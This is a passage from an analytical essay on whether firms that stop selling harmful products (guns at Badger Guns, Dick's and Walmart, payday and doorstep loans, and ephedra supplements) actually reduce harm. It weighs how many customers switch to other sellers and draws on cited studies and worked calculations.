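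The change didn't last. *Federal Amendments Aided Gun Sales to Criminals*, the university's account carried by ScienceBlog, describes a follow-up study of police and ATF records from 1996 to 2006. Badger seems to have kept to its policy for about 14 months, during which the number of its guns that soon reached criminals was down by 66 percent. Then, in 2003 and 2004, Congress passed the Tiahrt amendments. These stopped the ATF from publishing the data that had embarrassed the shop, and barred the use of such data in lawsuits or license revocations. They also prevented the ATF from requiring dealers to check their stock against their records. After the amendments took effect, the number of Badger's guns that quickly reached criminals rose by 203 percent.

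A 66 percent fall followed by a 203 percent rise returns a number almost exactly to where it started. But the rise may have begun from a higher level, since the shop had apparently abandoned its policy well before 2003. The increase extended beyond junk guns, and the researchers found no corresponding increase among guns sold by all other dealers, so a general rise in criminals' demand is an unlikely explanation. The dealer surrendered his license in 2006, after the ATF took action.

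The timing suggests that fear of exposure was a major reason for the shop's decision in 1999. That doesn't reduce the measured benefit of the decision, but it does affect how much to expect from a similar promise elsewhere, because a dealer who changes course because officials are watching can change back when they stop. The lapse after 14 months is harder to explain this way, because the amendments were still several years off.

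### Why a sale at one shop can do more harm

Gun researchers use "diversion" to mean the movement of guns from the legal market to the illegal one, a meaning unrelated to the diversion ratio. One common route is a straw purchase, in which someone who can pass a background check buys a gun for someone who can't. An ATF study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that 31 percent of the guns that reached criminals came through straw purchases and 31 percent through gun shows, with some overlap. A shop assistant who notices that a customer's companion is choosing the gun can refuse the sale, but many don't. In a study of dealers in the 20 largest American cities, more than half were willing to sell a handgun when the sale would have been illegal.

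Another ATF study found that about 1 percent of dealers had sold roughly 60 percent of the guns the agency traced to crime. This figure exaggerates the difference between dealers, because one that sells ten times as many guns would, all else equal, have ten times as many turn up in crime. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that 10 percent of the state's dealers had sold 95 percent of its crime guns between 2010 and 2021, but that the concentration was much weaker after allowing for how many guns each dealer sold.

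*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed guns sold in California from 1996 to 2021. The larger the share of a dealer's recent sales that had become crime guns, the more likely the guns it sold next were to become crime guns too, even after the researchers accounted for the type of gun and other characteristics of the dealer. At any given time after its sale, a handgun from a low-cost manufacturer was also 71 percent more likely to turn up in a crime than other handguns.

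That last figure helps to explain what changed at Badger. If all its handguns had been cheap ones, every customer had bought a more expensive model there instead, and the California ratio had applied in Milwaukee, the shop's crime guns would have fallen by about 42 percent. The actual fall was 73 percent, and it included guns that were never junk guns. So the benefit came from more than removing one product from the shelf. Either many of the riskiest customers stopped coming, or the staff also became more careful about whom they served.

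In the Badger case, the firm that held back was the most dangerous seller in the city. Customers who went elsewhere therefore mostly faced dealers whose sales were less likely to lead to crime, which is the opposite of the usual worry about restraint. Some of these customers may have found that nobody else would sell to them.

### Dick's Sporting Goods and Walmart

Large chains have held back longer and more publicly. On February 28, 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Dick's Sporting Goods announced it would stop selling assault-style rifles and would no longer sell any gun to people under 21. It had legally sold the gunman a shotgun a few months earlier, though he used a different gun in the attack.

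Page's *Dick's Sporting Goods Enters the Gun Debate* (2023), a case study of the company's communications, shows that this was one of several retreats, not all of which lasted. In 1988 Dick's quietly stopped selling handguns after teenage burglars stole some from a shop in Rochester, New York, but it reversed the decision years later when it expanded into Houston. It suspended sales of assault-style rifles at its main stores after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The following year it opened a chain of hunting shops, Field & Stream, that sold the rifles, so the company itself could recover some of the lost sales.

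The 2018 decision covered both chains. Dick's destroyed its remaining assault-style rifles, worth about $5 million, instead of selling them. A sale would have put all those guns into circulation, just as selling a polluting factory keeps it running. However, manufacturers could still make more.

Dick's then began removing all guns from some stores, starting in 2018 with 10 suburban stores where they sold poorly and adding 125 more in 2019. In March 2020 it said it would remove them from another 440 that year, and TribLive reported that fewer than 100 of its roughly 720 stores would still carry hunting supplies. The company chose stores with weak gun sales first, which limited its losses but also means that the number of stores overstates the sales it gave up.

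Estimates of Dick's lost sales vary. Fox 2 Detroit's *Dick's Sporting Goods reports $150 million in lost sales* gives an early figure of $150 million, or 1.7 percent of annual revenue. Ed Stack, the chief executive, later put the loss at about $250 million, which TriplePundit says his executives calculated. Wahba (2019), in *How Dick's sporting goods is building a post-gun future*, puts it at about $300 million for 2018. All three figures cover sales of every kind, including the boots and tents that hunters stopped buying there, so none of them shows how many gun sales Dick's gave up.

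The losses came partly from a boycott, which probably pushed the diversion ratio up. Someone who can't find an assault-style rifle at Dick's might do without, but a hunter who is angry with the company will go elsewhere even for an ordinary shotgun that Dick's still sells. According to Wahba, former customers went to the large outdoor chains Cabela's and Bass Pro, and to many local dealers. "The ones that are mad at us, we've lost them," Stack said. Several gun manufacturers also stopped supplying Dick's, and the industry's trade association expelled it.

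Dick's sales rose again in 2019. Ryan reports that sales grew in the final quarter of that year at the 135 stores without hunting departments, although guns had mattered least at those stores. Dick's filled the space with higher-margin goods. It therefore faced a better trade-off than CVS, which lost profitable sales of snacks and other goods when its tobacco customers left.

Within days, Walmart, the supermarket company Kroger and the outdoor-clothing retailer L.L. Bean also announced that they would stop selling guns to anyone under 21. The shooting and the public anger may have persuaded each of them separately, so the timing doesn't prove that Dick's led them to act. The chains that gained Dick's customers did not join in. The retailers that followed were mostly ones that, like Dick's, made their money mainly from products other than guns.

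Walmart had been limiting its gun sales for longer. It stopped selling handguns in almost all its stores in 1994 and assault-style rifles in 2015. The 2015 decision may not have been restraint, since Vice News reports that the company attributed it to weak demand. In September 2019, a month after a gunman killed 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the company announced that it would stop selling handgun ammunition and some types of rifle ammunition, and end its remaining handgun sales in Alaska. *McMillon to Associates* (2019) linked the changes to that attack and to the killing of two employees at a store in Mississippi.

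Fortune (2019) reported Walmart's forecast that its share of the American ammunition market would fall from around 20 percent to between 6 and 9 percent. That is a large withdrawal, but a drop in market share doesn't show whether people bought less ammunition. If Americans buy 100 boxes, 20 of them from Walmart, and Walmart gives up 13 of those sales, its share would be 7 percent if rivals sold all 13 boxes instead and about 8 percent (7 of 87) if nobody did. Both shares are within the forecast range, so the forecast can't tell us whether rivals replaced the lost sales.

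### Whether fewer people died

No study appears to have measured gun sales, injuries or deaths after Dick's imposed its limits in 2018, or after Walmart's decisions in 2015 and 2019. Such a study would be hard because the United States has no national register of guns and researchers have to infer sales from background checks or the number of licensed dealers.

*The Walmart Effect* (2021) compares counties that had Walmart stores with counties that didn't, before and after the company stopped selling handguns in 1994. It finds that the change reduced the suicide rate in affected counties by 3.3 to 7.5 percent through 2005, saving 425 to 998 lives a year. Homicides did not change. A plausible explanation is that a person in a suicidal crisis may not go on to a second shop, while someone who wants a gun for crime has more time to look and other ways to get one.

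But an effect this large is hard to believe. *Guns, Law Enforcement, and Death in the United States of America* (2025) estimates, from county data for 1995 to 2019, that a 1 percent rise in new gun sales increases gun suicides and gun homicides by about 0.15 percent each. Guns account for a little under half of suicides in those data, so a 3.3 percent fall in all suicides would mean a fall of about 7 percent in gun suicides, if other suicides stayed the same. At the estimated rate, gun sales would have to fall by almost half to produce that. For a 7.5 percent fall in suicides, they would have to fall by more than 100 percent.

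The direction of the study's estimated effect is more believable than its size. A single retailer's exit is unlikely to have changed suicide rates this much, even though handguns may matter more for suicide than guns in general and Walmart may have been the main seller in some rural counties. Counties with a Walmart also differed from those without one in many ways, so their suicide rates could have diverged for other reasons.

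In 2006 Walmart stopped selling guns of any kind at about 59 percent of its stores, and in 2011 it resumed sales at some of them. *The Walmart Effect* found no robust effect of either change on suicides or homicides. Suicides fell in the counties where Walmart never resumed sales, but Walmart chose where to resume them, and it probably had less reason to return to places where demand for guns was already declining.

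All of this assumes that an extra gun does harm on average, which some dispute. Levy argues that guns reduce violence and that governments should enforce existing laws before adding new ones. The county estimates are evidence against the first claim, because they measure the net effect of gun sales, including any crimes that armed citizens prevent, and deaths still rise with sales. The Milwaukee evidence gives more support to the second claim, since action against one lawbreaking dealer may achieve more than limits on thousands of law-abiding ones.

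### One seller among 55,000

The obvious objection to Dick's decision is that its customers could buy from many other sellers. Gundlach and colleagues put the number of federally licensed dealers at about 55,000 in the mid-2000s, and there is also a market in used guns where sellers need no license. With that many sellers, both simple models of competition give a diversion ratio very close to 1.

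Counting sellers understates the importance of the large ones. Dealers sold about 4.5 million new guns a year, an average of just over 80 each, whereas Stack described Dick's as one of the country's four biggest sellers. But even the biggest sellers had small shares. Axios' *Walmart to halt sale of ammunition for handguns, assault-style weapons* (2019) reports that Walmart ranked among the top three with about 2 percent of the market. The county estimates imply that if Walmart had stopped selling guns completely, and none of its customers had bought one elsewhere, gun deaths would have fallen by about 0.3 percent. With a diversion ratio of 0.9, the fall would have been 0.03 percent, too small for any study to detect. An industry report cited by Vice News estimated that all large retailers together sold only 12 percent of assault-style rifles.

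The two cases differ mainly in the harm per sale. The number of other sellers can't explain the difference, because Badger had a larger effect on Milwaukee than its many competitors would suggest. In a hypothetical city, dealers sell 10,000 guns a year, and 200 of those guns reach criminals. One shop sells 1,000 of the guns, including 120 of the 200 that reach criminals, and the other dealers sell 9,000, including the remaining 80. The first shop sells 12 crime guns for every 100 sales, and the other dealers sell fewer than one per 100.

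If the first shop gives up half its sales, it removes 60 crime guns. Even if all 500 customers go to other dealers, their purchases would add back only four or five crime guns at those dealers' usual rate. If instead a chain with 1,000 sales and the same low rate as the other dealers stops selling guns, it removes about nine crime guns, and if 95 percent of its customers buy elsewhere, their purchases would add back more than eight.

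The example attributes all of the risk to the shop, but some of it comes from the buyers. If determined traffickers moved from the first shop to other dealers, those dealers' rate would rise. The Milwaukee figures suggest that this happened only to a limited extent, probably because traffickers had chosen Badger for the ease of buying there.

For most of Dick's customers, who wanted a gun for hunting or sport, the risk probably changed little when they bought the same weapon from a different seller. The company could have made matters worse only if the new seller was laxer in a way that mattered. That is possible for buyers under 21, who may have gone to small dealers or gun shows, but nobody has shown that it happened. *Gun Dealer Density and Its Effect on Homicide* (Johnson and Robinson, 2024) found that homicides rose after the number of dealers in an area increased, which suggests that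 having fewer places to buy guns can help. The association was mostly confined to metropolitan areas and counties with a high proportion of Black residents. Dick's began with suburban stores that sold few guns, where the benefit was likely to be smallest.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement

A manufacturer can refuse to supply the riskiest dealers, an option a rival shop doesn't have. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American handgun makers, agreed to something close to this in a deal with the Clinton administration and several cities, which in return dropped or held back lawsuits against it. The company promised to put locks on its handguns, to work on guns that only an authorized user could fire, and to supply only dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Those dealers could sell at gun shows only if every seller there ran background checks, and a customer buying several handguns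 could take one home immediately but would have to wait two weeks for the rest. Smith & Wesson also agreed to act against dealers whose guns turned up disproportionately in crime.

These terms addressed known routes to the illegal market, including gun shows and purchases of several handguns at once. A federal study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that 22 percent of the handguns sold in 1999 and traced to a crime that year had been bought several at a time. Using documents that gun companies had disclosed in court, Gundlach and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors took few precautions on average, but that the precautions they did take reduced both the flow of guns to criminals and the crimes that followed. Gundlach had been an expert witness in the litigation, so their findings call for some caution, though the documents showed company practices that outsiders seldom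 see.

Smith & Wesson's promises had little chance to work. Gun owners and dealers boycotted the company, its sales fell heavily, and no other large manufacturer signed. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for more than $100 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million, with the buyer also taking on debt. Lawsuits that the agreement had not settled also lowered the price.

Customers who switched to another maker bought a handgun about as dangerous as the one they had refused, so the boycott itself probably changed the direct harm very little. It may have had a larger effect on other manufacturers, who could see what signing had cost Smith & Wesson. Dick's survived similar anger, losing roughly 3 percent of its revenue, but it sold mostly shoes, clothes and sports equipment, while Smith & Wesson depended on the gun owners who were boycotting it. Gun businesses have since gained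 another defense in state laws that penalize firms for restricting dealings with them.

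## Payday loans: when the borrower's need remains

Someone who can't get a payday loan still has the bill they needed it for, whereas a smoker who can't buy cigarettes may be better off. Lenders and their critics disagree about whether the loan or the unpaid bill does more damage. If the unpaid bill does more, a lender that stops lending does harm even when none of its customers go to a rival.

### What the loans cost and why people want them

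A payday loan is a small sum that the borrower agrees to repay, with a fee, on their next payday. In the United States, the borrower usually needs only a bank account and a regular income. Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016) put the average loan at $375 and the typical fee at $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks in *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans*. With about 26 two-week periods in a year, that fee amounts to an annual rate of roughly 390 percent.

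Someone who borrows $375 once and repays on time pays a $56 fee, which can be less than the cost of bouncing several checks. But few people borrow only once. Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) cites official figures for 2011 and 2012 showing that borrowers followed more than 80 percent of payday loans with another within 30 days. Bhutta and colleagues cite research that found the average customer is in debt for five months. Keeping a $375 loan going that long takes about eleven fees, or roughly $620, and the borrower still owes the $375.

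The reasons people run short of cash, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, include wages that arrive after a bill is due, unexpected expenses, and expenses that simply exceed income. A loan can solve the first two problems, but it makes the third worse, because the next paycheck has to cover the same expenses plus the fee. In survey data that Bhutta and colleagues used, 44 percent of people with payday, pawnshop and similar loans had borrowed for basic living expenses, and 13 percent for car or home repairs.

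The harm per loan, h, must therefore be net of any good the loan does. If a loan keeps someone's electricity on, h may be negative, and refusing the loan then adds harm whatever the diversion ratio. Repeat borrowing can increase the benefit of refusing. Of the eleven loans in the example, only the first met the original need, and the other ten refinanced it. A lender that refuses the first may prevent all eleven, even if the person borrows once elsewhere. If a lender refuses the sixth, the borrower has to find $431 at once and is much more likely to go to a rival.

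### When American banks stopped lending

Until 2014, six American banks offered a cheaper alternative, the deposit advance. These were loans, generally of no more than $500, to customers whose wages arrived by direct deposit. According to the CFPB's *Supplemental Findings on Payday, Payday Installment, and Vehicle Title Loans* (2016), none of the banks it studied charged more than $10 per $100. But nearly half of the users borrowed in at least three quarters of the months. Many therefore seem to have had as much trouble getting out of debt as payday borrowers do.

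The banks' exit was only partly voluntary. In November 2013 two federal regulators told the banks they supervised to check more carefully whether customers could repay and to discourage repeated borrowing. American Banker's *Wells Pledges Decision on Deposit Advances Soon* reported that Wells Fargo had already warned that such guidance would force it to drop its deposit advances. In January 2014 U.S. Bank (2014) announced that it was ending its advances to comply. Regions and Fifth Third had more choice because their regulator, the Federal Reserve, had voiced concern but not joined the guidance. The Consumer Federation of America noted that Fifth Third had planned to continue, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that the bank would also stop enrolling customers at the end of January. BOK Financial was the last to leave and still maintained that its advances met "a genuine need",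 according to American Banker's *BOK Completes Banks' Exit from Deposit Advance Market*.

To find out what the customers did next, the CFPB obtained data on 14.2 million accounts from the banks. It compared customers who had used advances with eligible customers who had not, over 25 months from mid-2013 to mid-2015. The users held about 8 percent of the accounts and were worse off from the start. They incurred a third of all overdrafts, and their accounts were six times as likely to show payments to a payday lender.

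By the end of the study, overdrafts had fallen to about 70 percent of their earlier level among both former users of the advances and the comparison group. Former users had averaged 1.53 advances and 1.15 overdrafts a month. If one in ten of the lost advances had become an overdraft, their overdrafts would have risen by about 13 percent relative to the comparison group's, but no such gap appeared. Their payments to payday lenders also rose no more than the comparison group's. In the first two months, however, former users spent 15 percent more days with a negative balance than before, and the banks wrote off slightly more than 1 percent of these customers' accounts. Both measures then fell back.

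The payday figures came from only two banks and mostly captured online lenders, since borrowers usually repay shops in person. The CFPB also couldn't see pawnshop loans or money from relatives. Even so, the exit probably did not raise the total cost of borrowing. Judged by fees alone, a payday loan at $15 per $100 was 1.5 times as harmful as an advance at $10, so the exit would have increased harm only if D exceeded two thirds. That would have meant about one extra payday loan a month per former user. Because a large share of payday lending was already online, an increase of that size would almost certainly have appeared in the banks' figures.

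The way the banks left may have helped. Some let customers repay what they owed in installments without further fees. The banks also left at almost the same time, so nobody could switch to another bank's advance. Even if only one bank had left, its customers would have found it hard to switch, because every bank in the study required customers to have held an account for some time before offering them an advance.

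### When some online lenders closed

In August 2013 the US Department of Justice began pressing banks to stop serving unlicensed online payday lenders. Baugh (2015), in *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, used bank records to follow 13,353 households that had borrowed online earlier that year. Of the 39 lenders in the records, 26 shut down, but the other 13 had made about 80 percent of the loans. The government forced these closures, but because most of the market stayed open, they resemble the exit of a single firm with a fifth of the market more than a state ban does.

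Households that had used a lender that closed cut their online borrowing from about $250 a month to $50. Households that had used only lenders that stayed open also cut theirs, from $180 a month to $100, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. If the first group's borrowing had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about $140 a month. Even if the remaining $50 came entirely from households switching to other online lenders, those lenders replaced little more than a third of the lost loans. In states where payday lending was illegal, the first group's borrowing fell to $10 a month.

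That last group also bounced 17 percent fewer checks and spent 3 percent more on consumption than households whose lenders had stayed open. The heaviest borrowers accounted for these gains, and light borrowers saw no change. Baugh couldn't identify loans from shops, so D across all payday lending may have been higher. But households that had merely moved their borrowing to a shop would probably not have bounced fewer checks.

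The lenders that closed were also the ones that ignored state limits on loan size. As with Badger Guns & Ammo, customers who switched mostly moved to more law-abiding sellers.

### What borrowers do after a ban or a price cap

A state ban removes every legal payday lender at once, so borrowers have to find another kind of credit or do without. Bhutta and colleagues compared Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire, which all banned payday loans between the January 2009 and June 2011 rounds of a national survey, with states that did not change their laws. The survey covered more than 45,000 households in each round. Far fewer people took payday loans after the bans, but more borrowed from pawnshops, so the number of people with high-cost loans did not change. Banks also closed more customers' accounts, which suggests more overdrafts. Credit card use didn't rise. Among the poorest households, fewer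 people switched, and total use of high-cost loans fell.

The study measures whether people borrowed, not how much. The average pawnshop loan is about $100, with a fee of about $20 a month. If every former payday borrower replaced a $375 payday loan with one $100 pawnshop loan, D would be 1 measured in customers but 0.27 measured in dollars. A pawnshop borrower who can't repay loses the pawned item but doesn't have to keep paying fees. Harm could therefore have fallen substantially even though people switched.

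When only one lender leaves, D should be higher than under a ban, as with cigarettes, but the replacement is usually another payday loan that does about the same harm. Quartz's *Banning payday loans sends desperate borrowers running to pawn shops* describes research suggesting that Ohio's ban may have moved lending firms into pawnbroking. A firm that stopped out of concern for its customers would be less likely to make that move. Bans also don't stop all payday lending, since people can still borrow online or across a state line. McKernan, Ratcliffe and Kuehn (2010), in *Prohibitions, Price Caps, and Disclosures*, associate bans with a 35 percent decline in use.

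In July 2007, Oregon capped payday loan charges at about $10 per $100 and required loans to last at least 31 days. The number of licensed outlets fell from 346 at the end of 2006 to 82 by September 2008. In *Restricting Consumer Credit Access*, Zinman (2008) compared payday borrowers in Oregon with those in neighboring Washington, which had no such cap. Phone surveys reached 1,040 borrowers around the time the cap took effect and 400 of them again five months later, half in each state. The share using any expensive short-term credit fell by 7 to 9 percentage points in Oregon relative to Washington. Many other Oregon borrowers turned to overdrafts or paid bills late.

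Oregon's borrowers also became more likely to be out of work or to report that their finances had worsened or soon would. Zinman concluded that the cap harmed them on average. But the sample was small, and five months is too short to see much of the benefit of escaping a cycle of repeat loans. A foundation financed by payday lenders paid for the survey, and four large lenders supplied the borrowers' names, though the foundation had no editorial control. The cap closed most of the state's payday shops, so borrowers probably turned to overdrafts and late bills more often than they would if only one firm had left.

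Morgan and Strain (2007), in *Payday Holiday*, studied payday loan bans in Georgia and North Carolina. After Georgia's ban in 2004, households there bounced more checks, complained more about lenders and debt collectors, and filed for bankruptcy at a higher rate than households in states that allowed the loans. Morgan and Strain found that households in North Carolina, which banned the loans in 2005, fared about the same as those elsewhere. A later paper by Morgan, Strain and Seblani replaced *Payday Holiday* and also found that bans increased banks' income from overdraft fees.

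The Georgia result is hard to interpret because other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. Campbell, Martinez-Jerez and Tufano found, according to Bhutta and colleagues, that banks in Georgia closed fewer accounts involuntarily after the ban. Such closures usually follow repeated overdrafts. These studies also cover whole states, where only a few percent of households use payday loans in a given year, so even a large effect on borrowers would be hard to separate from other changes. The effect of a single lender's exit would be even harder to detect this way.

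### Whether losing access hurts borrowers

The wider research is just as divided. Among the studies that Bhutta and colleagues review, Melzer looked at people in states without payday lending and found that those living near a state that allowed it had more trouble paying bills and were more likely to put off medical care than those living further away. Skiba and Tobacman compared applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff for approval, and found that access made bankruptcy more likely. But Morse found that people were less likely to lose their homes to foreclosure if they could get payday loans. Marginal Revolution reports that a study by Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman found that most common restrictions leave borrowers worse off.

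Several studies found little effect in either direction. Galperin and Mauricio (2015) examined credit records of US military personnel and found no long-term change in credit standing after a federal law capped their interest rates.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences between borrowers. Dobridge (2016), in *For Better and for Worse?*, found that access to payday loans helped households maintain their spending after hurricanes and blizzards, but that its effect depended on whether a household was in temporary distress. This fits Baugh's finding that the heaviest borrowers were the ones who benefited from losing a lender. A loan is most useful for covering a one-time gap and does the most harm when the borrower will need another loan to repay it.

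A lender that wants to reduce harm may therefore do better to refuse a borrower's sixth loan in a row than to stop lending altogether, provided it lets the borrower repay gradually. If it demands the full amount at once, the borrower may take the sixth loan from a rival.

### Provident and illegal lending in Britain

In Britain, former customers of legal lenders may turn to illegal ones. In May 2021 Provident Financial announced it was closing its doorstep lending business, which had sent agents to lend and collect small sums at people's homes since the 1880s. Choose's *Provident withdrawing from doorstep lending* says the business had about 311,000 customers. The closure was not an act of restraint. Credit Connect's *Provident confirms closure of doorstep lending division* (2021) describes the business as loss-making, and Debt Camel, a debt-advice site, reports that the official ombudsman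 was upholding 75 percent of complaints against it, many from customers who said they could never have afforded their loans.

Repeat lending was central to the business. Debt Camel argues that sending out collectors pays only if many customers borrow again and again for years. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's regulator, had just reviewed repeat lending. Credit Strategy's *Over half of borrowers regret using high cost credit products* reports that 37 percent of the repeat borrowers surveyed for that review had missed rent, mortgage or utility payments within six months to keep up with their loans.

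Other doorstep lenders didn't take Provident's place. *As one door closes* (Harding and Sales, 2023) reports that new doorstep loans across the whole market fell from 483,173 in the last quarter of 2019 to 99,994 in the last quarter of 2022. Rivals faced the same complaints and the same regulator, and 80 lenders left in those three years. If Provident had withdrawn by choice while doorstep lending was still profitable, rivals would probably have hired its agents and kept many of its customers.

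Provident directed former customers to credit unions and nonprofit lenders. Responsible Finance (2021), the nonprofit lenders' trade body, welcomed this, but these lenders could meet only part of the demand. Between 2019 and 2022, annual payday and doorstep lending fell by more than £1 billion, while credit union lending grew by £300 million. Even if all of that growth had gone to former payday and doorstep customers, it would have replaced less than a third of the lost lending, and much of it went to people on higher incomes.

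Harding and Sales also interviewed 287 people who had borrowed from illegal lenders in four parts of Britain. Doorstep credit was the legal source they had used most often before. They typically repaid double what they had borrowed, and although violence was rare, the threat of it was common. But since everyone in the sample had used an illegal lender, the interviews can't show what share of Provident's customers did so.

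National estimates differ too much to settle the question. An FCA survey in 2020 found that fewer than 0.5 percent of adults used illegal lenders, a figure the FCA said was probably too low. In 2022 the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank, estimated 2.5 percent for England. A charity's survey later that year found that 16 percent of lower-income households owed money to unlicensed lenders.

In a Social Market Foundation survey, 6 percent of short-term borrowers said that without their loan they would have gone to an unlicensed lender other than family or friends. If the other 94 percent had not borrowed at all, an illegal loan would have to be about 17 times as harmful as a legal one to cancel the benefit of removing the legal loans. This estimate is rough, because people may not admit that they would use an unlicensed lender, or may not foresee it, and for a borrower facing threats the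 harm could well be that large. The calculation also assumes that the legal loans did harm on balance. The FCA concluded that losing access to them was on the whole good for low-income, high-risk borrowers.

### Selling a cheaper loan

A careful lender can also stay in the market and charge less. Shops that make only payday loans seem to have little room to do this, since about three quarters of Oregon's outlets closed when a cap made them charge $10 for a month instead of $15 for two weeks. Zinman notes that fixed costs and unpaid loans can account for the usual price. Banks could charge less for deposit advances, probably because they already held the customers' accounts and could see their wages arriving.

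Cheaper credit doesn't necessarily draw people away from payday lenders. *Does Increasing Access to Formal Credit Reduce Payday Borrowing?* followed American payday borrowers whose credit reports improved when an old bankruptcy dropped off. Their credit card limits and approval rates rose sharply, but they took no fewer payday loans, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a very small reduction. The borrowers also took out more high-cost installment loans online.

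Convenience may explain this. In the survey that Bhutta and colleagues used, more than half of payday borrowers said they chose a payday loan over a bank loan because it was easier or faster to get, or the lender's hours or location suited them. Only 16 percent said they didn't qualify for a bank loan, and another 21 percent said banks don't lend such small amounts. A bank that offers existing customers a few hundred dollars within minutes would have a better chance of competing than one that offers a credit card. Some large American banks have sold small installment loans since about 2018, but it isn't clear how many of their borrowers would otherwise have gone to a payday lender.

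The alternatives have changed since the banks stopped offering deposit advances. In the United States, cash-advance apps lend small sums against a user's next paycheck, and earned-wage services pay workers early for days they have already worked. Both can cover a gap before payday but leave less money once payday comes, so people whose expenses exceed their income can still end up borrowing repeatedly. In Britain, payday loans, doorstep loans and rent-to-own together shrank from about 4 percent of outstanding consumer credit to 0.3 percent in a decade, according to Fair4All Finance's *Access to Credit* (2024). Over roughly the same period, the Centre for Social Justice's *Beyond the Tipping Point* (2025) describes rapid growth in "buy now, pay later" credit, which spreads the cost of a purchase but seldom provides cash for rent.

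If a payday lender withdrew in 2026, more of its customers would therefore probably move to other lenders than the American closures of 2013 and 2014 suggest, at least where app stores' rules on high-cost loans let the new apps reach them. Whether this would increase harm depends on what the apps charged and how often people borrowed again.

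## Supplements and medicines: when buyers cannot see quality, or seek out the laxer seller

Borrowers can compare what lenders charge, but someone buying a herbal weight-loss pill usually can't tell from the bottle whether the maker tested it. A maker that takes more care may therefore win no extra customers. With prescription opioids, which are strong and addictive painkillers, people who want to get high learn which pharmacies ask questions and go to the ones that don't. Better information would help careful makers of herbal pills, but it would only help these opioid users find a lax pharmacy sooner.

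### Selling care that nobody can see

In the United States, a dietary supplement can go on sale without official approval. A drug company has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Porter explains in *Dietary Supplements* (2007) that a 1994 law reversed the burden of proof for supplements, so the FDA has to show that a product is unsafe before removing it from the market.

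In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose testing costs $2 a bottle, and buyers would pay $5 more for a tested bottle if they could recognize one. Because they can't, a maker that tests and raises its price by $2 loses customers to makers that don't test. If it doesn't raise its price, it earns $2 less on every bottle. Some careful makers will stop testing and others will leave the market, even though buyers would have paid for the tests. When a careful maker leaves, its customers move to products that look the same and may be worse. The diversion ratio, D, is then high, and if rivals also do more harm per unit, the firm's exit can pass the break-even point.

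### The companies that dropped ephedra

Ephedra is a desert shrub that contains the stimulant ephedrine. American companies sold it in pills for losing weight and building muscle, and doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and seizures. The FDA proposed dose limits and warning labels in 1997, but withdrew the dose limits in 2000 after critics objected that reports of illness among users didn't prove ephedra was the cause. For several years, companies in most of the country could decide whether to keep selling it.

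UCSF's *Restriction or ban of Ephedra supported* (2003) describes a study which found that ephedra products made up less than 1 percent of herbal supplement sales in 2001 but 62 percent of the reports about herbs to poison centers. On those figures, ephedra had at least 160 times as many reports per dollar of sales as other herbs. But the FDA, in the Federal Register (2004), cited other estimates of ephedra's market share, ranging from 4.3 to 33 percent. If the highest is right, ephedra had only about three times as many reports per dollar. Publicity may also have prompted some of the reports.

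Large sellers began to leave the ephedra market in 2002, when EAS, a maker of sports supplements, stopped producing ephedra products. From November, the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven refused to cover its franchisees for liability claims over ephedra, and most of them stopped selling it, according to The Tan Sheet's *7-Eleven ceases ephedra sales*. The manufacturers Twinlab and Herbalife also gave up ephedra in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Fans of Herb Had Moved On to Newer Supplements*. GNC, the country's largest chain of supplement shops, stopped selling it at the end of June 2003. CVS, which stopped selling tobacco in 2014, followed on August 1, 2003.

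Few of these companies said they were acting to reduce harm. GNC's chief executive said ephedra was safe when used as directed and attributed the decision to "the current business climate", according to Pink Sheet's *GNC First Quarter Sales, Excluding Ephedra, Hold Steady* (2003). CVS also called ephedra safe. Natural Products Insider's *Major Pharmacy Bans Ephedra Products* (2003) quotes a CVS executive explaining that several communities where it had stores were moving to ban the products. Sidney Wolfe, whose consumer group had petitioned for a federal ban, told the Los Angeles Times that losses in court had made the manufacturers uninsurable. Insurance costs affected the whole industry at once, which may explain why so many companies stopped selling ephedra within about a year without needing to follow one another's example.

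Other firms kept selling ephedra. Metabolife kept its leading ephedra pill on the market alongside a new ephedra-free version. New Hope Network's *Ban threats speed ephedra decisions* reported that NBTY, a manufacturer and retailer in New York state, had no plans to stop and warned that it would have to leave its home town if the county banned ephedra. On the day GNC stopped, TribLIVE's *GNC pulls ephedra* reported that convenience stores and truck stops throughout Pennsylvania still had plenty. GNC had begun asking customers for proof that they were at least 18, so some of its former customers may have moved to shops that checked less carefully. When the FDA announced in December 2003 that it would ban ephedra supplements, it wrote to more than 60 firms that had been making them.

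At least one of the remaining companies grew quickly. NVE, which made an ephedra pill called Stacker 2, told a court that its annual revenue rose from $29 million in 2000 to $80 million in 2003, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *NVE Pharmaceuticals Challenges Ephedra Ban* (2004). New Hope Network's *Lawsuits Begin in Ephedra Ban Controversy* (2008) reports that ephedra accounted for at least three quarters of the $80 million, so NVE's ephedra sales must have at least doubled. NVE was suing to stop the ban, so it had reason to emphasize how much it stood to lose, and some of the growth probably came before its rivals left. Still, the increase is roughly what one would expect if some of those rivals' customers had switched to NVE.

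### What the poisoning reports show

Poison-center records cover the whole market, including the companies that went on selling ephedra. Emery reports in *FDA ban nearly wiped out deaths, poisonings from ephedra* that ephedra poisonings peaked at 10,326 in 2002, started to fall before the ban took effect in April 2004, and were down to 180 by 2013. Cases with major effects, which usually required critical care, fell from 108 in 2002 to three or fewer a year by 2008.

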